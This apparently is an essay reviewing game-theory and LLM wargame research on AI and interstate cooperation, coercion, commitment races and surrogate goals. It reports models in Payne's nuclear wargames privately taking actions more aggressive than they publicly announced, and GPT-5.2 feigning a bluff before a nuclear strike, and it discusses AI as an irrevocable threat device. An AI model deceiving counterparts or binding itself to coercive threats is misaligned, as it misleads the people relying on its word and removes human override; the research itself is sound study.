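Even the cooperative strategies could conflict. One of them, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. The second-placed strategy takes from players who always share, because such players reward defectors, so it and Chivalry take from each other. When Glass simulated strong selection, players who always share died out in about 80% of starting mixes. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and protected them.

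### Promises that nobody enforces

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closer to the situation of rival states. In each period, two players choose whether to attack or do nothing. From best to worst, a player's possible outcomes are attacking a peaceful opponent, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Any attack ends the game, so the victim can't retaliate later, much as with Fearon's gunslingers. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games against a copy of itself in each of four conditions.

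| Condition | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages | 42.5% |

The known end led to war every time, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

The last row shows a third fewer wars when players could send non-binding messages, apparently because the prospect of talking, rather than anything they read, made them more willing to hold back at the start. Players sent their first message together with their first move, and neither could read the other's message until the second period. By then, all but about one of the 34 wars in this condition had begun. Hardly any player in either two-player condition of unknown length attacked after a peaceful first period, so the experiment barely tests whether messages could stop a war that was about to begin.

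*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) measured more directly whether models do what they announce. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, a leader publicly announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72–75% of the time, and Gemini only half the time. More worryingly, Claude was less reliable at higher levels of escalation. When it chose low-level actions, they matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its highest-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Claude's reliability at low stakes thus built up trust that it broke when the stakes were high. Its opponents had a record of its past behaviour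 but did not adjust to this pattern.

GPT-5.2 misled its opponents in a different way. In one game against Gemini, it showed restraint for most of the match. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear escalation but carried out only a conventional operation. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 tended to bluff, and it predicted another conventional move. On turn 19 GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear strike campaign.

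Both results suggest that an AI's track record is reassuring only if the AI has faced equally high stakes before. But Payne's rules allowed deception and rewarded winning, and the models were playing leaders described as inclined to take risks. A model instructed to keep its word might have behaved better.

### Threats and escalation

Threats did not work well in Payne's games either. After one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or a strike, the other backed down only 25% of the time. When the action was at least as serious as using a battlefield nuclear weapon, this fell to 18%. Most often the opponent escalated in turn.

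At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Full-scale nuclear war happened only three times, twice because the simulation randomly made a leader's chosen action more extreme, as an accident might. No model used the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position.

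The models' behaviour also changed with whether the game had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models. With one, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have misjudged how it would behave in a crisis that had one.

Payne suggests, based on one game, that credibility can speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude believed each other's threats, and the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, and they played 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Credibility seems to make a player's intentions matter more, whether they are aggressive or peaceful.

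Earlier wargames had produced similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five models ran eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis. The models could choose from 27 actions, including negotiation. All five escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and they tended to start arms races.

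Escalation looks much less common in the largest study so far. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% of the time (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23% of the time (the Chinese model GLM). They very rarely recommended using them. Gemini did so most often, at 1.9%, although it also advised against any escalation more often than the other models did.

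GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the models alone cannot explain the difference in escalation rates. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, with no opponent and nothing to win, while Payne's models played many turns of a contest that one side had to lose. Each study's escalation rate therefore depends heavily on its design, and neither rate is a forecast of what an AI would do in a real crisis.

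Small changes in the question also affected the models' choices. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike made such choices more common. Language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

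The models did not always give the same answer when a question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. This weakens the argument that a rival could predict an AI delegate's behaviour by testing a copy. At these settings, which allow some randomness, the rival could estimate how likely the delegate is to choose war but could not know in advance what it will choose. Developers can remove most of that randomness, but the wording of a question and the order of its options would still affect the answer.

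### Comparisons with people

Payne had no human players, so he compared the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because nobody dies in a simulation, and human players of wargames may also use weapons they would never use in reality. A better test gives people and models the same exercise. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that did this with national security experts, using a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive than the experts.

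Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with groups of American MBA students in four exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a US wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about what random choice would produce, since each decision offered three to six options.

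Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students' choices were in the middle of the range, and Gemini and Claude were among the models whose severity rose most. These results do not support a simple claim that AI is more warlike than people. However, the models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as the choices became harsher, so a negotiator who judged them by their explanations would have thought them more conciliatory than they were.

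The models agreed with the students most in the wildfire exercise, where the players had a common problem, and least in the Arctic exercise, where they were rivals. Nobody knows whether real heads of government would have made the same choices as the students.

### Who enforces the deal

Agents cooperated most in the games where the experimenter enforced their commitments, but rival states have no experimenter to do this for them. In *CoopEval*, a player that accepted a contract could not refuse to pay. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each program exactly as its owner submitted it. In Glass's game, the judge made every decision, so a player could not promise one thing and do another.

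Enforcement that works only some of the time may not deter defection. In the contract described earlier, a player gained 1 point by defecting and faced a penalty of 1.5 points. If the penalty were collected only half the time, it would average 0.75 points, and each player would again do better by defecting. The contract works only if the chance of collecting is above two-thirds. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse a penalty of any size.

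The experiments with enforcement are still useful because they show that current models can recognise, draft and accept a good binding deal, at least in simple games with known payoffs. None of these experiments tested whether models can make a deal binding when no one else will enforce it. The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis requires both abilities.

The games also gave each model the final say over its own moves, leaving out the governments that could overrule a real delegate.

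More realistic experiments would be fairly easy to run. Chupilkin suggests adding private information and shifts in power, which Fearon and Powell blame for many wars. Researchers could also let one player grow strong enough to ignore a contract it had signed, or make the players build and pay for their own enforcement. If the weaker player foresaw the danger and the two still found terms they could both rely on, that would be much better evidence for the hypothesis than a high rate of cooperation under an unbreakable contract.

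## Credible threats and coercion

If a state can use an unbreakable contract to prove that it will disarm, it can also use one to prove that it will destroy a rival's ports unless the rival hands over territory. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that many cooperative skills are also useful for coercion, which means getting something from others through threats or force. An AI might learn to coerce as a by-product of learning to cooperate, because if it can get others to believe its promises, it can probably get them to believe its threats.

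### The advantage of having no choice

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of such threats in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he argued that a negotiator can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

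The seller might still find the third party and pay them a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to bind themselves. Readable code and tamper-proof hardware might provide one.

A threat to do what one would do anyway is only a warning. Schelling was more interested in threats that the threatener would prefer not to carry out. Suppose a threatener demands 4 units from a target, and carrying out the threat would leave the threatener 1 unit worse off and the target 10 units worse off.

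| | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | +4 | −4 |
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −1 | −10 |

If nothing binds the threatener to act, the target can safely refuse, because the threatener would lose 1 by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. But if the threatener has visibly bound itself to act, the target will give up 4 to avoid losing 10, and the threatener never has to carry out the threat. Even if the target is unsure, it does better to give in when it sees more than a 40% chance that the threatener is really bound.

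The target can reverse this by binding itself first. If the threatener can see that the target will refuse whatever happens, it gains nothing by making a threat and might lose 1, so it doesn't make one. Whichever side visibly binds itself first therefore wins, but if both do so at once, both lose.

One way Schelling suggested to make a threat credible was to delegate it to an agent who is rewarded for carrying it out and doesn't bear the consequences. An AI system could be such an agent. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can support threats as well as cooperation. They expect that AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more frequent by letting a state attach a credible threat to a complicated set of demands.

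Complicated demands have been hard to enforce. Schelling advised threateners to leave as little as possible to judgement, because if the limits are vague, both sides will look for an excuse to say that the target hasn't crossed them. A threat to retaliate if a rival "supports rebels" is weak because nobody can say exactly what counts as support. An AI could weigh the evidence and still be bound to act on its conclusion, so a threatener could make demands even when no simple tripwire can detect a violation.

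### Why the target must also believe a promise

A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if complying makes the harm less likely. The threatener must therefore also give a credible assurance that it won't inflict the harm if the target complies. Suppose the target loses 10 if the harm occurs and 4 if it complies. If the threatener is certain to act after a refusal and acts after compliance with probability *q*, the target loses 10 by refusing and an average of 4 + 10*q* by complying. Complying is better only if *q* is below 0.6.

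The target must also consider later demands. If it expects two more demands of 4 after the first, it would pay 12 in total by giving in each time, so it does better to refuse immediately and lose 10.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) uses this logic to explain why the United States so often fails to coerce weaker states despite having the world's strongest armed forces. (Dafoe also named the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis.) A powerful state's threats are more believable because it would probably win a fight, but its assurances are less believable because it can always come back with another demand.

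In the 1990s Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to UN weapons inspectors that however much Iraq complied, "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us again". In 2002–03 the United States refused to promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up his banned weapons, so he had little reason to cooperate. Libya's leader, Muammar al-Gadhafi, did get such assurances before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. The United States intervened against his regime in 2011, which may make other governments less willing to trust American assurances.

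Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) calls this the "assurance dilemma" and reports that strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time.

To test their theory, Cebul and colleagues asked 1,028 Americans in 2018 to imagine a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers, and threatens to harass American forces in the region. Respondents read different versions, which varied in whether China or the United States was the stronger military power there, and whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or pressed Vietnam for more.

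When China was stronger in the story, respondents found its threat more believable, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and its assurance less believable, by about 0.2 points. Overall, its greater power made them less willing to resist. A record of restraint towards Vietnam made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat. It also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. The directions of these effects match the theory, but their sizes may not carry over to governments, because the respondents were members of the public reading a short story.

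The earlier example shows what could happen if AI solved the assurance problem. The target will pay at most 10 times the amount by which paying reduces the chance of harm. The probabilities below are invented.

| | Chance of harm if target refuses | Chance of harm if target pays | Most the target will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker threatener | 60% | 10% | 5 |
| Stronger threatener | 95% | 60% | 3.5 |
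| Stronger threatener with a binding assurance | 95% | 0% | 9.5 |

With these numbers, the stronger threatener can extract less than the weaker one because its victims don't trust it. If an AI could bind the stronger threatener to leave victims alone after they paid, that threatener could demand almost three times as much. Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, works better if the criminals can prove they will restore the data.

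AI that makes assurances credible would probably make extortion more profitable and more common. It would also prevent some of the harm that now occurs when targets refuse demands because they expect to be punished even if they comply. If the United States could have bound itself to leave Saddam in power, the 2003 invasion might not have happened. Weaker states would benefit more from a commitment not to attack them at all, the kind of restraint that *Demonstrating Restraint* discusses, because an assurance that depends on obedience still leaves them facing attack if they disobey.

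### Automatic retaliation

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would start a nuclear war that destroyed the threatener too, because the target can assume that no sane leader would do it. Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, in which a state raises the risk of a disaster that neither side wants. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) repeats his example of two mountain climbers roped together. One climber can't credibly threaten to jump, but can move closer to the edge until the other gives in.

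Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A 1% chance of war is then as bad as a certain loss of 10, which is enough to make the target give up 4. But each refusal carries that risk, so after 50 refusals the chance of at least one war would be about 40%.

Automation offers a more direct way to make such a threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a computer doesn't factor in whether a nuclear launch is irrational unless someone has programmed it to. The best-known precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand". Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders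 were dead.

Hammond and colleagues cite Dead Hand as an automatic and largely irrevocable commitment. But as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system still relied on a person at the last step, so it is an imperfect precedent for an AI that would launch by itself. Dead Hand was also meant to guarantee retaliation, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a similar system could help an aggressor.

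In one study, British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO countries to stop them from helping. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more believable than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. Some evidence also suggested that automating the threat made it more believable or effective than leaving the decision to people, but the results were not consistent across the three samples. Automation therefore seems to give a coercer a modest advantage at most, although a rival that had inspected the system might take it more seriously than respondents who had only read a description.

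Automated threats could also backfire. Compared with vague threats, they made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. The public, but not the politicians, also thought automation made accidental nuclear war more likely. This belief might discourage a state from automating its weapons, or encourage one that wanted to frighten its opponents.

The fear of accidents is reasonable. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and didn't pass the warning on. An automatic launch system would have had nobody to make that judgement.

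Leaving a person in charge doesn't guarantee that they will question an automated system's decision either. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted its decision.

Automation also removes a chance to reconsider after the target has refused. Schelling noted that both sides then want to escape the commitment, because the threat has failed and carrying it out would only hurt them both. Diplomats can use this time to find a face-saving excuse, but an automatic system acts whether or not they have found one. Hammond and colleagues suggest letting AI systems renegotiate their commitments when circumstances change. But they point out that a threat may be credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene, the same trade-off that comes with an override for automatic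 penalties.

Binding a threat also makes disproportionate threats more practical. Schelling wrote that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Nobody would believe a human leader who threatened nuclear war over fishing rights, but they might believe the same threat from a machine that nobody could switch off. If the threat worked, it would not be carried out and its size would make no difference, but a failed sensor could trigger it by mistake, and a larger threat would then do far more damage.

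### Refusing to pay

The obvious defence is for the target to make itself unable to give in before anyone threatens it. Businesses have long done this. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm and locks, and bank vaults with time locks that no employee can open early. A robber gains nothing by threatening someone who can't comply. A government could similarly give its AI delegate no authority to make concessions under threat, and let rivals inspect the delegate to confirm this.

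A milder version restricts what the delegate can discuss. Schelling imagined trade negotiators who were instructed to talk only about tariffs on cheese and cars, so they couldn't respond to a threat to raise some other tariff. But a threatener can address the government directly.

Refusing can also build a reputation that deters later threats. In the example, the target loses 10 by refusing and 4 by paying, so a refusal that future threateners can see leaves the target better off if it prevents at least two later demands of the same size. Hammond and colleagues similarly point out that states that refuse to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives at first but save more over time.

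Policies of refusing to give in to threats work only if threateners can tell who has adopted them. If a threatener has committed to act against anyone who refuses, and can't tell in advance which targets will give in, it may threaten targets who have adopted such a policy and then carry out the threat.

| Share of targets who would pay | Threatener's average gain | Targets' average loss |
|---|---|---|
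| 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 7 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 8.5 |
| Below 20% | Threats don't pay | 0, if the threatener makes none |

As more targets refuse, the threatener gains less but the targets suffer more, until so few would give in that threats stop being worthwhile. Governments as a group could therefore be worse off if only half of them adopted a policy of refusal than if none did. Each government that gives in also makes it more worthwhile to threaten the others.

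Readable AI would help targets who refuse to give in to threats, because a threatener could see this and leave them alone, but it would also expose targets who would give in. A threatener with a copy of a target's AI could test demands on the copy to find the largest one it would accept. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier research by Kovařík and others found that the ability to simulate other agents can help when distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

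A target's commitment to refuse doesn't deter a threatener that has already committed to carrying out its threat, or one that doesn't notice or believe the target's commitment. The target then loses 10, when it would have lost only 4 by giving in. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, add that commitments to refuse harm the other side, which gives it a reason to resist them. They prefer surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless.

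### Devices that can only make promises

Ideally, AI systems could bind themselves to cooperate but not to do harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses several commitment devices for AI agents, including escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts, in which people agree to contribute to a project only if enough others do. These devices mostly move money, so they seem less dangerous than an automatic missile. But a party could still use one to make a threat credible by putting up a bond that it would lose if it didn't follow through, much like Schelling's house buyer. To prevent this, whoever ran the device would have to recognise and reject such terms.

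Schelling noticed that the person who receives a promise can release the other party from it, while a threat works only if its target can't cancel it, because the target always would. So a device that let the affected party cancel any commitment could help here by supporting promises but not threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would never want to release A from a commitment to hold back, so the deal would survive. But if A committed to bombing B's ports, B would cancel that commitment immediately.

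This rule would also block some useful commitments. Many agreements need a penalty for cheating that leaves the enforcer worse off, and a cheat would cancel that penalty. The rule wouldn't prevent unfair bargains either. In the earlier example, A could commit to a deal that gave it 4.2 and B only 1.2. B would have no reason to cancel the deal if the alternative was mutual defection, which gave B 1.

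A more serious problem is that a device limited to promises could still help an extortionist. A state with a strong army and a history of using it may already have credible threats and lack only a believable promise to stop once its victim complies. Nobody would cancel that promise. The device would provide the binding assurance listed in the last row of the earlier table of threateners.

For the same reason, being unable to make a promise can sometimes protect people. Schelling's example is the secret ballot, where voters can't prove how they voted, so they can't sell their votes or be threatened into voting a certain way. A government that can't prove it has complied with a secret demand has similar protection. Technology that let governments prove compliance would be useful for arms control, but it would also help anyone who wanted to make secret demands of them.

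Law can distinguish some of these cases by the purpose of the commitment. Courts don't enforce contracts to commit crimes, and a law against paying ransoms can make a victim's refusal more believable. Schelling suggested that the authorities could confine a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper had nobody to negotiate with, though he admitted this might be impractical. For AI agents, Hammond and colleagues propose limits on where they can operate, rules on who is liable for the harm they do, and identifiers that would let agents build reputations. An agent could also earn a reputation for carrying out threats, but this is harder than earning one for honesty because the agent would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and escape punishment afterwards.

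Law is weakest between states, where no court can reliably stop a powerful government. Hammond and colleagues cite efforts to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A ban on automatic launch would be one of the more promising limits, because a state can't coerce others with a system they don't know about, so it would have to reveal that it had broken the ban. That would make the ban easier to enforce than most arms control agreements, although a state could still secretly build such a system to ensure it could retaliate after a first strike.

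### When is a threat legitimate?

All these defences need a way to tell extortion from legitimate deterrence. An AI that ignored every threat would also ignore a neighbour's warning that it would resist an invasion. Cooperation also relies on punishment. *Back-fire Risks*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, notes that social norms can't work if agents can't punish those who break them.

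Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threat as an announcement that one will do something harmful unless the other side complies, when one would otherwise have no interest in doing it. By this test, a person who demands money for not smashing a shop's windows is making a threat, but a shop owner who warns that the shop will close unless its rent comes down is not, if staying open at the current rent would lose money. The test doesn't separate extortion from deterrence, however. A country whose cities have been destroyed may gain nothing from destroying the attacker's cities, yet most governments with nuclear weapons consider it legitimate to threaten to do so.

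Another approach is to distinguish threats by what they demand. Deterrence tries to stop the other side from doing something, while compellence tries to make it do something. This matters for AI because the two depend differently on assurances. Cebul and colleagues point out that a state practising deterrence is already leaving the other side alone, so its promise to continue is easier to believe. A state that demands a concession has to convince its target that it won't demand another. Better assurances would therefore help compellence more than deterrence, which is a reason to be cautious about building them.

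But a state can present almost any demand as deterrence. In the experiment on British politicians, Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons only if NATO took certain actions, so the threat had the form of a deterrent, but its purpose was to protect Russia's invasion of Estonia. To classify that threat correctly, an AI would need to know that Russia had no right to be in Estonia, which it could not learn by analysing the threat's wording or the payoffs. Rivals could write agreed borders and rights into the AI systems they both rely on, as they might write in the terms of a treaty. But in the disputes most likely to lead to war, such as those over Taiwan or the Senkaku Islands, the two sides disagree about those borders and rights.

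## Incompatible commitments and ways to limit the damage

When two states disagree about their rights, each may use its AI to bind itself to a demand that it considers fair. If the two demands add up to more than there is to share, the states end up in a conflict that neither wanted, because neither can back down.

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a simple example of incompatible commitments. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor AI into demanding 60% of it. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has done the same. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs.

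### The race to commit first

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) explains why AIs might rush into such commitments. It considers agents that choose their actions only by the expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless doing so would invite too many more. As with Schelling's threats, the agent that commits first therefore has the advantage.

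An AI that predicts its rival's commitment and adapts to it has in effect let the rival commit first, even if the rival acts later. Both AIs would benefit if both took longer to learn and think before committing, but each can gain by committing a little sooner than the other.

Even a commitment to resist bullying can start a war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing unfair demands but define fairness differently. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each side 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A receives about 67 and B about 33. Economists have respectable arguments for both. If A commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, A demands 67 and B demands 50, and each punishes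 the other for bullying.

The longer verification takes, the more likely the two sides are to make incompatible commitments. Suppose each AI would lock in its demand at a random moment within the same 100 days, unless it had already seen the other's. If verification takes one day, the chance that both lock in is about 2%. If it takes ten days, the chance is 19%. Racing makes this worse because it brings the two commitments closer together. If both AIs try to commit within the first ten days, the chance that both lock in is 19% even when verification takes only one day.

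Faster verification would help, but Clifton points out that transparency can also make the race worse. A state that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device before it is finished. But in Chicken, throwing out the steering wheel is pointless unless the other driver can see it, so transparency also gives each side more reason to commit.

Rivals could agree to a waiting period before any commitment takes effect, so that they could withdraw incompatible demands. But each would then want to prove that it would not be the one to withdraw, which would start a new race.

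### Why conditional demands may not help

A conditional commitment could help avoid incompatible demands, but DiGiovanni explains that an AI might reject one because the other side could exploit it. Suppose A demands 60 of the 100 units unless it finds that B has already locked in 60, in which case A accepts 40. If B can read this condition, B can lock in 60, leaving A with 40.

If A makes an unconditional demand for 60, it gets 60 if B yields and 0 if B doesn't. When A thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to yield, that is better on average than a certain 40. If both sides think this about each other, both demand 60 and both get nothing.

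Conditional commitments work better in the prisoner's dilemma, where "I will hold back if you do" gives the other side nothing to exploit. By contrast, a promise to back down if the other side stands firm rewards it for standing firm.

### Would more capable AIs avoid the race?

Kokotajlo thinks that even an intelligent AI might not foresee the disaster in time to make a better commitment, because the race pushes AIs to commit before they have thought enough to find one. People rarely carry out devastating threats today, but he argues that an AI could make an irrevocable commitment just by changing its code, and might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. Brutal threats and costly fights also do happen among people, especially where no authority stands over them, as is the case for states.

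He held these views tentatively and wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem. His argument is strongest for an AI that can bind itself permanently before it can reason well about bargaining.

Some researchers hope that updateless decision theory would help. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything, whereas an ordinary agent picks the best action given what it has learned. The updateless agent needs no commitment device, because it already does what it would have wanted to commit to. It can also resist extortion, since a policy of never giving in often looks best in advance.

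But two updateless agents can still clash. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to "making a bunch of commitments all at once", and DiGiovanni also counts a decision to follow the theory as a commitment. Suppose A initially believes B is 80% likely to yield to a firm demand for 60. By that estimate, a policy of standing firm is worth 48 and a policy of backing down is worth 40. An updateless A will keep demanding 60 even after learning that B has also committed to demanding 60, whereas an ordinary agent would settle for 40. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless, and he later wrote that he was glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

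An AI could reduce the danger by accepting unfair demands only some of the time. If A considers 50 fair and accepts a demand for 60 with probability 0.8, B gets 48 on average by demanding 60, so it does better by asking for 50. This works if B understands A's policy before committing to a demand. If B has already committed to demanding 60, or sincerely thinks 60 is fair, the two still fight a fifth of the time.

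A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that a superintelligent AI (ASI) could escape its rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Within days the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Under this more modest aim, AIs may still sometimes make incompatible commitments.

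### Keeping the demands but softening the conflict

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements as a general way to limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever bargaining strategies they began with. Typically, both sides keep making the demands they would have made anyway, but agree in advance on a less destructive outcome if those demands clash. They don't need to agree on what is fair, and neither gives up any bargaining power.

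For example, two states could bargain as if failure meant war but, if they failed, use the war simulator described earlier instead of fighting. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions and "counting coup" as historical precedents. In counting coup, Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each demands either 60 or 40. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If both demand 60, they fight and each gets 0.

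If they have no way to settle who will yield, there is an equilibrium in which each demands 60 with probability 0.2 and 40 otherwise. Demanding 60 then brings an average of 48 (0.8 × 60), and so does demanding 40 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40), so neither side gains by changing its strategy. Both demand 60, and therefore fight, 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose they find a milder form of conflict that leaves each with 20. If their demands stay the same, each side's average rises by 0.8 (4% of 20) to 48.8. But each side now has a reason to demand 60 more often, because if the other still demands 60 only a fifth of the time, demanding 60 brings an average of 52 and demanding 40 still brings 48. In the new equilibrium, each demands 60 a third of the time.

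| | Chance that each side demands 60 | Chance of conflict | Average for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict leaves each with 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| Conflict leaves each with 20, demands unchanged | 20% | 4% | 48.8 |
| Conflict leaves each with 20, demands adjusted | 33% | 11% | 46.7 |

Once the sides adjust their demands, both are worse off than before they softened the conflict. A side that demands 40 gains nothing from a milder conflict, but it becomes more likely to face a demand for 60. Insurers call this moral hazard, where people take more risks when they bear less of the loss. A safe Pareto improvement is therefore safe only if demands stay the same, so the parties need some way to stop it from encouraging higher ones.

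### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are a type of safe Pareto improvement that deals with threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) named it and proposed that an AI adopt a "meaningless" extra goal as a honeypot for threats.

In the earlier example of a threat, the threatener demanded 4 units, and carrying out the threat would have left the threatener 1 unit worse off and the target 10 units worse off. A surrogate goal would work as follows:

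1. The target picks a harmless act that costs the threatener just as much, such as burning 1 unit of the threatener's own money.
2. The target makes its AI respond to a threat to burn the money exactly as it would respond to the real threat.
3. The threatener checks that the AI really does this.
4. The threatener threatens to burn the money instead of harming the target.

Suppose the AI gives in to either threat 60% of the time. The threatener gains an average of 2 units from either one (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1), so it loses nothing by switching to the harmless threat. The target loses an average of 6.4 units to the real threat (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10) but only 2.4 to the harmless one.

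The threatener gains nothing from making the harmless threat instead of the real one unless the target AI makes the harmless threat slightly more attractive. DiGiovanni suggests making it take slightly fewer resources to carry out. If the AI took a threat to burn 0.9 units as seriously as the real threat, the threatener's average payoff would be 2.04. The AI could instead become less likely to give in to real threats, but Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this could backfire if a threatener failed to notice the surrogate goal and made a real threat.

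In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes private information as another obstacle. The two sides may not know how attractive each kind of threat is to the other. A target that misjudged this might choose a surrogate that took too many resources to threaten, and the threatener would keep making real threats.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and a harmless one. In one scenario, a company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, the company threatens to burn its own money. A model passed if it gave in to the harmless threat as often as it had originally given in to the real one.

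Telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, worked best, and a three-step method was close behind. In three separate prompts, the model checked whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote that threat as the real one, and responded to the rewritten version. The model answering the last prompt never saw the original, so it couldn't stand firm on the grounds that nobody would get hurt.

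The three-step method had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also collected 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these by roughly 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. A simple instruction changed them by more than 10 points when the models answered without reasoning first.

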